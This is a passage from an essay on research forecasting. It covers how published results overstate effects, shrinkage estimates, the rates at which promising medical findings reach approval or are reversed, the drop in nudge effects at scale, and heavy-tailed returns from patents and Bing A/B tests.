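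If the methods are variants of one another, or the team scores them all on the same test data, their errors overlap and the best one will stand out less. The number of attempts still matters, and papers often leave it out. Ioannidis cited artificial intelligence as a field where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only their "best" results. Researchers who automate the search and report only its best method can make many more attempts.

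### Selective publication, flexible analysis and weak baselines

Published results can be too good for several reasons, and a reader can sometimes tell which one applies. When the reason is selective publication, weak results are missing. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) collected one result from each of 326,060 medical abstracts and found far too few just short of significance. They estimated that a significant result was about 11 to 15 times as likely as a non-significant one to appear in an abstract, and their most cautious calculation gave a range of 7 to 25. Some of the missing results are presumably in the body of the papers, so the ratio overstates how many studies went unpublished.

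Another sign of selective publication is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. In *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes*, small trials gave odds ratios about 15% more favourable than large trials, and 19% more favourable if they came out before the first large trial. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without treatment.) The small trials also had more problems with missing data and outcome measurement, so selective publication may not be the whole explanation.

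Flexible analysis produces more results just past the significance threshold than a smooth curve would predict. A researcher who tries five independent analyses of data that contain no effect has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result. Real alternative analyses overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers may try many more than five. Chen and colleagues excluded barely significant results when they estimated the true effects, partly to limit this problem. In a single paper, the best signs of flexible analysis are a departure from the registered plan or an effect that depends on one choice about whom to exclude.

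A weak baseline is harder to detect because the result may still replicate. Suppose a new method scores 80 on a test and an older one scores 74, but the researchers spent months adjusting the new method and ran the old one on its default settings. Anyone who repeats the comparison will find the same 6-point gain. If someone adjusts the old method with equal care and it scores 79, the gain falls to 1 point. A reader can look for a baseline that scores lower than other teams have reported for the same method. Baselines like this are a known problem in comparisons of optimizers, the procedures that adjust an AI model during training.

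More data will not fix a weak baseline, because many studies with the same flaw give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), a long essay on flawed research methods, makes the general point that random error shrinks as studies accumulate while systematic error stays the same.

### How much clinical trials exaggerate

Medicine has the best data on exaggeration, because the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews holds the results of tens of thousands of randomised trials. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed 23,551 of them. It estimated how widely the true effects vary by measuring the variation in reported results and subtracting the variation that random error would produce. That estimate implies that the median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect, although researchers usually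 plan for 80% or 90%.

They used that spread to calculate what to expect of a trial given its P value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

| P value of the trial | Median overstatement of the effect | Chance that the direction is right | Chance that an exact repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 74% | 91% | 26% |
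| 0.01 to 0.05 | 56% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 41% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 35% | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 16% | nearly 100% | 86% |

When a trial only just reaches significance, the treatment therefore probably has some effect, but the trial probably overestimates its size. Results that are not significant (the top row) exaggerate even more, so journals could not end the problem by dropping the threshold. The calculation assumes that each trial's estimate is free of systematic error and that small true effects are more common than large ones. Any bias in the trials would add error that these figures do not include.

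Very large effects usually shrink a great deal when other trials are taken into account. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, searched 85,002 Cochrane comparisons for significant odds ratios of 5 or more. The first published trial had one in about 10% of the comparisons, typically based on only 18 patients with the outcome. When they pooled these first trials with the other trials on the same topic, 90% of the effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. When the very large effect first appeared in a later trial, the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60.

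An odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big effect, though smaller than first reported. On a logarithmic scale, effects from first trials kept about 58% of their reported size, and those from later trials kept about 41%. These percentages are somewhat too high because the pooled figures include the trial that reported the very large effect. Of 500 topics that the team examined closely, 46 kept a very large effect with strong evidence, and none concerned deaths. Only one treatment in the whole database had a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a technique for oxygenating the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure.

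Early results also overstate effects outside treatment research. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first reports of a link between some factor and a disease with later pooled analyses. Even among 256 first reports that the later evidence confirmed, 59% had overstated the effect by more than half. In SCORE, van Aert and colleagues combined each original study with its replication and corrected for bias. Their estimates were much closer to the replication result than to the original.

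### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage means moving a reported effect toward what is typical for its reference class. The simplest version assumes that the true effects in the class follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance τ², and that the study adds random error with variance s². If the study reports an effect b, the probability of each possible true effect β is proportional to

exp(−β²/2τ²) × exp(−(b − β)²/2s²)

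The left-hand factor favours effects that are common in the class, and the right-hand factor favours effects close to the report. Their product is largest where β/τ² = (b − β)/s², and solving for β gives

best estimate = b × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The product is itself a bell curve, so its peak is also its average.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in its first trial, with a standard error of 5, and the true effects of similar drugs have a standard deviation of 4. The formula multiplies the reported effect by 16 / (16 + 25), or 0.39, so the best estimate is 4.7 points. If a much larger trial had reported the same 12 points with a standard error of 1, the multiplier would be 16/17 and the estimate 11.3. If similar drugs lower blood pressure by 3 points on average, the forecaster shrinks the result toward 3 instead of zero, and the estimate from the small trial becomes 3 + 0.39 ×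 9, or 6.5.

The forecaster has to estimate the variance of the true effects from past studies. If their reported effects have a variance of 41 and the typical error variance is 25, the variance of the true effects is about 41 − 25 = 16. The past studies must include the disappointing ones, or the forecaster will overestimate how common large effects are.

Van Zwet and Cator showed that shrinkage removes the winner's curse if the assumed spread of true effects is right. Shrinkage already accounts for the result having attracted attention because it was large, so a forecaster who shrinks an estimate and then discounts it again for the winner's curse corrects for the same problem twice.

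The discount should also allow for systematic error, and one rough method is to add the square of its typical size to the error variance. If studies of blood pressure drugs are typically off by 3 points for reasons other than chance, the small trial's error variance rises from 25 to 34 and its estimate falls from 4.7 to 3.8. The large trial's error variance rises from 1 to 10, and its estimate falls from 11.3 to 7.4. The allowance matters more for the large trial because that trial has little random error.

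Fitting real data requires a more flexible curve. Chen and colleagues applied one to a trial in which hospital patients learned to clear their bodies of the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA. The trial reported a hazard ratio of 0.70, just over two standard errors from no effect. Shrinkage moves the ratio to about 0.80, so a 30% reduction in infections becomes about 20%. They estimate a 31% to 33% chance that an exact repeat would be statistically significant.

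### Discounting too much

The right discount varies from result to result. SCORE's median correlation fell by 60%, but for a typical Cochrane trial with a P value below 0.001, the right discount is about 14%. Discounting such a trial by 60% would give a less accurate estimate than accepting the reported result.

Shrinkage can also hide a real difference. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials of a drug that worked on average but did nothing for one group of patients. The ordinary estimate for that group was right on average, but several shrinkage methods pulled it toward the other groups' results, giving an estimated benefit of roughly a quarter to a half of the drug's average. For whichever group came out worst in each simulated trial, however, the ordinary estimate of benefit was much too low, and shrinkage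 removed most of the error. Strong shrinkage therefore suits a group picked because its result stood out. The forecaster should shrink a group's result less if there was a good reason beforehand to expect that group to differ.

A single bell curve discounts very large results too heavily when a class contains a few enormous effects. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) instead describes the Cochrane trials with a mixture of four bell curves, one of them very wide and covering 7% of trials. Under that mixture, a result two standard errors from zero is multiplied by 0.64, which shrinks it to about 1.3. Applying the same multiplier to a result of 10 standard errors would give 6.4. The mixture gives 9.7, because a result that far out almost certainly belongs to the wide curve, where large effects are common.

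The Cochrane trials may even understate how common very large effects are, because some treatments likely to have them never go through a randomised trial, as Ioannidis acknowledged in Williams's report on the study of such effects, *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). For example, nobody would form a comparison group by withholding resuscitation from people who collapse in the street. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues collected historical examples of treatments whose effects were so dramatic, compared with what would have happened without them, that bias was a very unlikely explanation.

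Chance does not explain a result 10 standard errors from zero, but a weak baseline or a flawed measurement could. Shrinking the estimate to account for random error barely changes it. A forecaster learns more by checking what the researchers compared the result with and whether another team gets the same result with a different method.

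## How often true findings reach lasting use

A true finding can be large enough to matter and still never help anyone outside the laboratory. Medicine has the best records of how often this happens, because researchers can trace findings through trials and licences over decades. Most of those records start from published claims, some of which were false, so the recorded success rates are lower than the rates for true findings alone.

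### Promising claims, twenty years on

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six major journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and found 101. By October 2002, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively. With so few successes, the true licensing rate for such claims could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

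Nearly three quarters of the claims were never tested in patients in a randomised trial. Some had presumably failed in unpublished laboratory work, and others may have lacked a sponsor. Claims with a company employee among the authors moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as the rest. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, took this as a sign that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the beginning. But companies may also pick the ideas with the best prospects, in which case recruiting a company author would do little for a weak idea.

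The 5% licensing rate is a share of all 101 claims, both true and false. If 40% of them were true, about the rate at which positive results in cancer biology replicated, and all five licensed technologies came from that group, then about 12% of the true findings were licensed and one in 40 came into wide use. The 40% is a guess for research this old, but even if only 20% of the claims had been true, three quarters of the true ones would have gone unlicensed.

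### From animals to approved treatments

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, drew on 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments. They based their main figures on the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, to give each one time to succeed.

| Treatments for | Number | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Won approval |
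|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health disorders | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory diseases account for more than half of the treatments but almost none of the approvals. Without them, the approval rate would be about 10%. The bottom three rows include too few treatments to be reliable. For example, the 20% for cancer is three treatments out of 15. The sample may also make animal research look more successful than it is, because people are probably more likely to review translation from animals to humans in fields where something has already reached patients.

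Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, even though the approval rate was only 5%. The 86% is a ratio of two success rates, not the chance that a treatment that works in animals will work in people. For example, if 80% of a treatment's animal studies and 69% of its human studies were positive, the ratio would be 86%. The human studies included small, uncontrolled ones, and they relied on the original researchers' own judgements of whether their results were positive. Only 50% of the randomised trials were positive.

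Some treatments fail in people because the animal experiment was an easier test. Researchers often tried stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, but stroke patients tend to be old and have other illnesses. In research on cardiac arrest, animals typically received a drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, and patients after about 19.4 minutes. A virus designed to attack cancer shrank 80% to 100% of tumours in animals and at most 24% in people.

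Strict regulators might also be rejecting treatments that work, but Ineichen and colleagues think weak design in animal studies and early trials is the more likely reason for the low approval rate. If they are right, many of the 95% of treatments that never won approval had no real effect. A forecaster who has already lowered a claim's odds because the effect may not be real would therefore count that possibility twice by applying the full 5% approval rate.

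Drugs that have entered clinical trials do only slightly better. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 5% to 10% of them eventually win approval. Similarly, in Ineichen's figures, a tenth of the treatments that reached a human study went on to approval.

Entwistle and colleagues reviewed 1,257 experiments on small animals with acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage. They found evidence that 20% of the experiments had led to human trials. Those experiments involved 83 drugs with a known outcome, and regulators approved three (3.6%) as new treatments for the injury studied in animals.

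That rate depends on a strict definition of success. Four more drugs had approval for the same injury with some qualification, such as a similar drug having come first, and counting them raises the rate to 8%. Adding another 29 that had approval for a different condition raises it to 43%. These include statins, which doctors were already prescribing to lower cholesterol, so their approval is no evidence that the injury experiments were right. But a drug already on the market was hardly a candidate for approval as a new drug, so it isn't a clear failure either. Excluding all 29 from the count gives a success rate of 3 in 54, or 5.6%.

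### When a trial overturns standard practice

Doctors sometimes use a treatment for years before a good trial shows it is no better than an older or simpler alternative. Researchers call this a medical reversal. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

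*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. About 1,640 of the trials tested established practices, and 24% of those resulted in a reversal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower rate in cancer journals, where 64 of 495 trials of established practices (13%) were reversals.

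Researchers tend to re-test the practices they doubt, so none of these percentages is the share of all medical practice that doesn't work. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. If researchers re-test the 100 that look most doubtful and find that 40 are useless, the reversal rate is 40%, although only 10% of all practices are useless. The percentages could also be too low, because a practice that nobody has re-tested may never have had much evidence behind it. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* cites an analysis of Cochrane reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions.

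To learn how often new findings get overturned, researchers can follow them forward from publication. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, describes a study that did this for 408 trial findings relevant to primary care. Later evidence had reversed 35 of them, or 9%. Some of the others may have survived only because nobody checked, and reversals can take a long time. Novella also reports that the reversed cancer practices had been in use for a median of nine years.

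*How to think about medical reversals* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises some doubt about what the list of 396 counts as a reversal. One entry is a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues included because deaths from breast cancer did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimate was 17% fewer deaths with screening, with a plausible range from 34% fewer to 4% more. That result leaves the benefit unproven but does not show that there is none.

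In most genuine reversals, researchers discover late that a practice never worked. These cases show that wide use is poor evidence that a finding is real. American regulators approved bevacizumab, a drug that cost $88,000 per patient per year, for advanced breast cancer in 2008. They withdrew that approval three years later because the drug had not lengthened patients' lives.

### Nudges in government

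Outside medicine, some of the best evidence on what happens at scale concerns nudges. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler form, that leaves people's options and incentives largely unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges from academic journals with every eligible trial that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered 23 million people.

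The average effect of nudges was 7.3 percentage points smaller when governments used them than in published academic studies, a drop of about five sixths. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of this gap. So roughly 5 of those points were never a real effect, and the published nudges probably had a true average effect of 3 or 4 points. In their 2020 working paper, the median academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than 6 points, while the median government nudge had 10,006.

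A forecaster who has already corrected a published effect for selective publication should expect a further drop of about 60% in this case, from roughly 3.6 points to 1.4. Most of that drop comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, whereas the government units relied on letters and emails.

People who knew the published research expected too much. When DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the government average, the median guess was 4 points. Those who worked on nudges for a living were much more accurate, with a median guess just under 2 points.

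Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, analyzed 123 trials and found that nudges had smaller effects on people who began with little motivation, and that effects looked larger when researchers measured the outcome narrowly. Both factors helped explain the gap between academic and government results, even after allowing for publication bias.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Text reminders from a Californian hospital system raised COVID-19 vaccinations at its own sites by 2.8 points within four weeks. When Saccardo and colleagues counted vaccinations anywhere in the state, the effect fell to 1.0 point, and over eight weeks it was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. The reminders had mostly changed where and when people got a vaccine they would have got anyway. Getting a dose earlier may have had some value in a pandemic, but the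 reminders would have done almost nothing to help a health department increase the final number of people vaccinated.

Even when a nudge works, the office that tested it may not adopt it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 73 trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities adopted a nudge from only 27% of them. The strength of the evidence was a poor predictor of adoption. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from the paper reporting that cities adopted the nudge 25% of the time even when its estimated effect was negative.

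The best predictor of whether a city adopted a trial's result was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. This also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the pattern more to inertia than to money. Experts had expected the strength of the evidence to matter more than it did. A forecaster should not assume that a result with strong evidence is much more likely to be adopted, at least in organisations like these.

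### Why advances drop out of sight

People may stop talking about a true finding because it fails outside its original setting, costs too much, is replaced by something better, or becomes too ordinary to mention. These cases look much the same to someone looking back.

Of these, only failure outside the original setting counts against the finding itself, and even then the finding may have some use. A drug that protects the brain only if doctors give it within ten minutes could still help a patient whose heart stops during surgery.

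Cost can keep a sound treatment from most of the people it would help. Ioannidis pointed out in 2004 that HIV treatment is of no use where it can't reach even 5% of the patients who need it. If there is a plausible way to make a treatment cheaper, though, cost may only delay its use. Companies may also abandon a promising compound before it reaches patients, and the rising cost per new drug makes that more likely.

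Many treatments that work are replaced by better ones. Prasad and colleagues found 756 articles reporting a new practice that beat the standard of care, and 146 reversals. The 756 overestimates how many treatments were replaced, because published trials exaggerate benefits and doctors don't always switch. Even so, treatments are probably replaced by something better more often than they are found never to have worked. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* distinguishes the two by counting dropped advice as a reversal only if no new recommendation replaced it. By that definition, it found 11 reversals in 129 guidelines over thirty years.

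A successful finding can look like a failure once it becomes standard practice, because people stop mentioning it. Hospitals, for example, don't advertise that their surgeons sterilise their instruments. A finding can also last by contributing to other research. Ooi and Chapman (2003), in *An analysis of newspaper reports of cancer breakthroughs*, collected the cancer "breakthroughs" that a Sydney newspaper had reported between 1992 and 1994 and asked an expert to assess each of 30 about ten years after the reports. Eight (27%) were in practice or soon would be, and later research had failed to support 13 (43%). But the experts also judged that nine had contributed significantly to later research and that ten had found uses in other diseases.

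One newspaper story described a genetically modified virus for treating brain tumours. Doctors were not using it in 2003, but the expert who judged the story credited it with contributing to later work. Another story covered freezing tumours with a probe, which its expert said might suit a few patients, although other ways of destroying tumours showed more promise. The percentages are rough because only one expert judged each story and some of the answers conflict.

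Some true findings are still in use even though nobody connects them with the original discovery, and counting them as failures makes the success rate too low. Suppose that of 100 true findings, 25 are in use under their original name, 15 are in use but no longer connected with the discovery, 10 were useful for years until something better replaced them, and 50 never reached use. A search for the original names gives a success rate of 25%, but 40% are in use today and 50% were used at some point.

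### How long to wait before calling it a failure

Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could see a videophone. It did not replace the telephone, and for decades people cited it as a classic example of a technology that nobody wanted. Some said callers would not want to put on make-up first. *Timing Technology* describes an aunt video-calling her daughter on an iPhone in 2012, and concludes that the early videophones had not been good enough. Anyone who judged the idea 20 or even 40 years after the fair would have recorded a failure.

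The same problem affects medical base rates. When Ineichen and colleagues included treatments less than ten years old, the share that had reached a human study fell from 50% to 45%. If success means an approved medicine, the iPS method counted as a failure until March 2026.

A forecaster can allow for time with a short formula. Let p be the share of claims that will ever reach lasting use, and F the share of those eventual successes that arrive by a given year. The success rate in that year is p × F, and the chance that a claim still unused by then will succeed later is

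p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

Suppose 20 of every 100 claims eventually succeed, half of them within ten years and 90% within twenty. After ten years, 10 have succeeded and 10 of the other 90 still will, so a claim that hasn't yet succeeded has about an 11% chance of doing so. After twenty years, only 2 of the remaining 82 will succeed, so the chance falls to about 2%.

Medical findings seem to follow this pattern. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. The videophone is an exception that people remember because it came back, while they have forgotten many old ideas that never did. A long wait is less discouraging when the technology an idea still needs is known and improving, as cameras, screens and networks were for video calls. Progress in that technology is then a better guide for forecasters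 than the number of years that have passed.

### Estimating the chance of lasting use

The evidence suggests the following procedure:

1. Write down what will count as success, for whom and by what date, including how to treat an advance that people absorb or replace.
2. Find past cases that had got as far as this one. A treatment with only animal evidence starts at about 5% for approval, and a drug entering human trials at 5% to 10%.
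3. Check whether the base rate already includes false claims. If it does, and there is separate evidence that this claim is true, raise the rate accordingly.
4. Compare the original test with the intended use, looking at who took part, how researchers measured the outcome and how people will receive the new method.
5. Ask who would have to change their routine, who would pay, and what else could do the same job by then.
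6. Adjust for the date.

Suppose a drug works in mice, a second laboratory replicates the result, and a forecaster then puts the chance that the effect is real at 80%. About 5% of animal-tested treatments win approval. If 40% of those treatments had real effects, and only treatments with real effects were approved, then 5/40, or 12.5%, of the treatments with real effects won approval. The drug's chance of eventual approval is therefore 0.8 × 12.5%, or 10%. Half of the approved treatments in Ineichen's review won approval within ten years of the first animal study, so the drug's chance of approval by that point is about 5%.

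If the drug is for stroke, the forecaster should start with a much lower estimate, because only about 1% of treatments for circulatory diseases won approval. The estimate should be higher if a company has been involved from the start, though by less than the eightfold difference in speed might suggest. There are too few cases to estimate a rate for wide use, since Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had only five licensed technologies to follow. The forecaster has to judge the chance of wide use from the drug's likely price, its rivals and how easily doctors could fit it into what they already do.

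## How a few successes come to produce most of the benefit

Whether a drug with a 10% chance of approval is a good investment depends on how much approved drugs turn out to be worth. The average value of past successes is an unreliable estimate when a few of them account for most of the total, because that average can change several-fold depending on whether the record happens to include one of the biggest.

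### The lognormal and the Pareto

The lognormal is one of two distributions that researchers often use to describe such outcomes. The logarithms of its values follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of σ, the average value is e^(σ²/2) times the median. With a σ of 2, the average is 7.4 times the median, and 84% of cases fall below the average.

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x is

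P(value > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible value and the exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare. If α is 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. If α is 1, it only halves the chance, and the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite.

For any α above 1, a short calculation gives the share of the total that the top fraction q holds. The cutoff for entering the top q is m × q^(−1/α). The average of all values above a cutoff is the cutoff times α/(α − 1), and the average of the whole distribution is m times the same factor. The factor cancels, which leaves

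share of the top q = q × q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α)

An exponent of 1.16 gives the 80/20 rule, named after Vilfredo Pareto's observation that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) notes that the same rule implies that the top 1% hold about 53% of the total.

| Distribution | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
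|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% |

The Pareto distribution with exponent 1.16 and the lognormal give similar figures for the top 10% of successes but different ones for much smaller top fractions. A study that reports only the top 10% therefore can't show whether one success in a thousand produces most of the benefit. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes that lose something at every step, warns that people often fit a power law, such as the Pareto, without checking whether a lognormal fits better.

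### Why multiplying makes outcomes unequal

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley offered one explanation for such lopsided results. He counted publications and found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, a much wider gap than exists in how fast people run a mile.

Shockley suggested that a researcher must clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, lists the eight he named, which include thinking of a good problem, knowing when to stop and write up, and persisting after a journal asks for changes. If output is proportional to the product of a researcher's abilities at these eight hurdles, someone 50% better than average at each will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average person.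 The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve, so the product tends toward a lognormal distribution.

Zener (1968), who extended the model, reported that more than a third of the staff in one data set had no output. Multiplication can explain that too, because one factor near zero brings the whole product close to zero.

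The value of a discovery is also roughly a product of several factors, such as the number of people who use it, the benefit to each and the years it stays in use. Suppose each of these three factors is equally likely to be 1 or 10, independently of the others. The eight combinations are worth 1, 10, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100 and 1,000. The most valuable eighth of discoveries then accounts for about 75% of the total value, even though no single factor varies more than tenfold.

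Some readers of the blog post proposed a different cause, cumulative advantage, in which early success brings money and collaborators that make later success easier. Either cause would produce a skewed record, but a forecaster should draw different conclusions about a past winner depending on the cause. Under cumulative advantage, the winner may have been lucky at the start and only slightly better than the rest.

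### Patents and inventions

Shockley counted papers, which doesn't measure their worth. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, analyzed eight datasets on the returns from inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10% accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the dataset.

If those returns follow a Pareto distribution, the exponents range from about 1.47 down to 1.03. If they are lognormal, the average is between 2 and 45 times the median. Returns are very unequal in either case, but the data are consistent with widely different estimates of how much the very largest successes matter.

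In 1986, the economist Ariel Pakes estimated what European patents were worth to their owners from records of which ones they paid to renew. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports that the most valuable 10% of patents accounted for 69% of the total value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half accounted for between 2% and 7%. According to the business school IESE (2026), fewer than 10% of patents are worth what they cost to secure. IESE also notes that the most technically extreme breakthroughs do not bring the largest economic gains.

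### Small changes to a search engine

Patent records rarely show what would have happened without the invention. Online companies have better evidence because they can run A/B tests, in which they show a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who see the usual one. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

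Most ideas did almost nothing. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, while the best idea improved the measure by 1.5%. The average measured effect was about 0.001%, which adds up to roughly 1.5% over 1,466 tests, about the same as the best idea alone. Without that idea, the average would be close to zero. People at the company valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

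Azevedo and colleagues then separated the true effects from random error and estimated a tail exponent of 1.15. The average idea was slightly harmful, so Bing would have got worse if it had adopted everything it tested. It gained by discarding the bad ideas. A later version of the study, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas.

The exponent also affects how a company should test its ideas. In their model, if it is above 3, the company should screen ideas carefully and run a few large tests. If it is below 3, many small tests are better, because most of the value comes from very large effects, which a small test can detect. They calculated that a test with 1 million Bing users would capture 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%,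 if the extra ideas were as good as the existing ones.

Azevedo and colleagues warned against applying their figures to newer products or to other fields such as anti-poverty programmes. In a second paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), they cited evidence of similarly heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) fits bell curves to the results of three Netflix programmes. That is only weak evidence of thinner tails at Netflix, because anyone can fit a bell curve to heavy-tailed data.

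### Noise and the choice of measure

Random error can make gains look concentrated even when no idea works. Suppose a company tests 1,000 worthless ideas, the errors follow a bell curve, and it counts every positive result as a gain. The top 10% of ideas will appear to account for 44% of the gains. But the top 2% will appear to account for only 12%, so ordinary random error cannot explain the 74.8% share at Bing.

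Faulty tests are a more serious concern. A bug that produces a few huge false effects would make the tail look heavy even if the true effects followed a bell curve. Azevedo and colleagues excluded tests with warning signs, such as groups of unexpectedly unequal size, but a single undetected fault could still change the conclusion because so much of the total depends on a few results.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. Across six measures of the same Bing tests, the estimated exponent ranged from 0.84, which implies an infinite average, to 4, which would give the top 1% only about 3% of the total. The two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important than the short-run ones, had the highest exponents. For one of these, the measured effects varied no more than they would from random error alone, so the tests are of very little use for identifying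 which ideas had lasting value. Some of the ideas that did best on the short-run measure may have had little long-run effect.

Adding failures to the data also raises the top share. Suppose the best 10 of 100 patents hold half the value. If a researcher adds 100 worthless applications, the top 10% becomes 20 patents, which hold more than half the value, although no patent has changed in value. This may partly explain why Pakes found less concentration in Germany, where the data covered only granted patents, than in the UK, where they covered applications.

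Small samples have the opposite effect, because they tend to miss the largest values. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* shows that the top share in a sample is lower, on average, than the true share. It suggests that the richest 1% in Pareto's Italy probably held closer to 70% of the land, rather than the 53% that the 80/20 rule implies.

### Right about every claim, wrong about the field

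Suppose one claim in 100 is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth nothing. The average claim is worth 10 units, so if each costs 5 to pursue, the field returns twice what it costs. The field is therefore a good use of money, even though a sceptic who predicts that each new claim will come to nothing will be right 99 times in 100.

The sceptic's mistake is easy to make because short records usually support it. A sample of 20 claims has an 82% chance of containing no winner, and so an average of zero. In the other 18% of samples, the average is at least 50, which is at least five times the true average. The sample averages are correct when averaged over many samples, but someone who sees only one short record will probably underestimate the field.

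The same problem affects the drug in the opening example. Suppose 90% of approved drugs are worth $200 million and 10% are worth $10 billion. Multiplying the 10% chance of approval by $200 million, the value of a typical approved drug, gives $20 million. The correct average is 0.1 × (0.9 × $200 million + 0.1 × $10 billion), or $118 million, nearly six times as much. A forecaster should therefore report the most likely outcome for people choosing a single treatment and, separately, the average for people funding a hundred projects.

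Scherer and Harhoff concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme merely because most of its projects fail. Taken too far, that advice would protect any programme, since its managers could always say the big success was still to come. Suppose a forecaster thinks a field is equally likely to produce one winner per 100 projects or none at all. The chance that the field has winners falls only to 45% after 20 straight failures, but to about 5% after 300.

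Backing more projects makes the result steadier, but more slowly than people might expect. With thin-tailed returns, a funder needs four times as many projects to halve the typical error in the average. With Pareto returns and an exponent of 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and with 1.16 about 150 times. Scherer and Harhoff likewise found that even large portfolios leave substantial variability. (A real distribution must end somewhere, because no product can have more users than there are people, so a large enough portfolio would eventually do better than these figures suggest.)

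Heavy tails also change how much evidence a forecaster should require before acting. Azevedo and colleagues (2019) calculated that a Bing engineer should adopt a costless idea even when its measured gain is only half a standard error above zero. If adoption costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, the measured gain should be at least 2.4 standard errors above zero.

### The case for many small improvements

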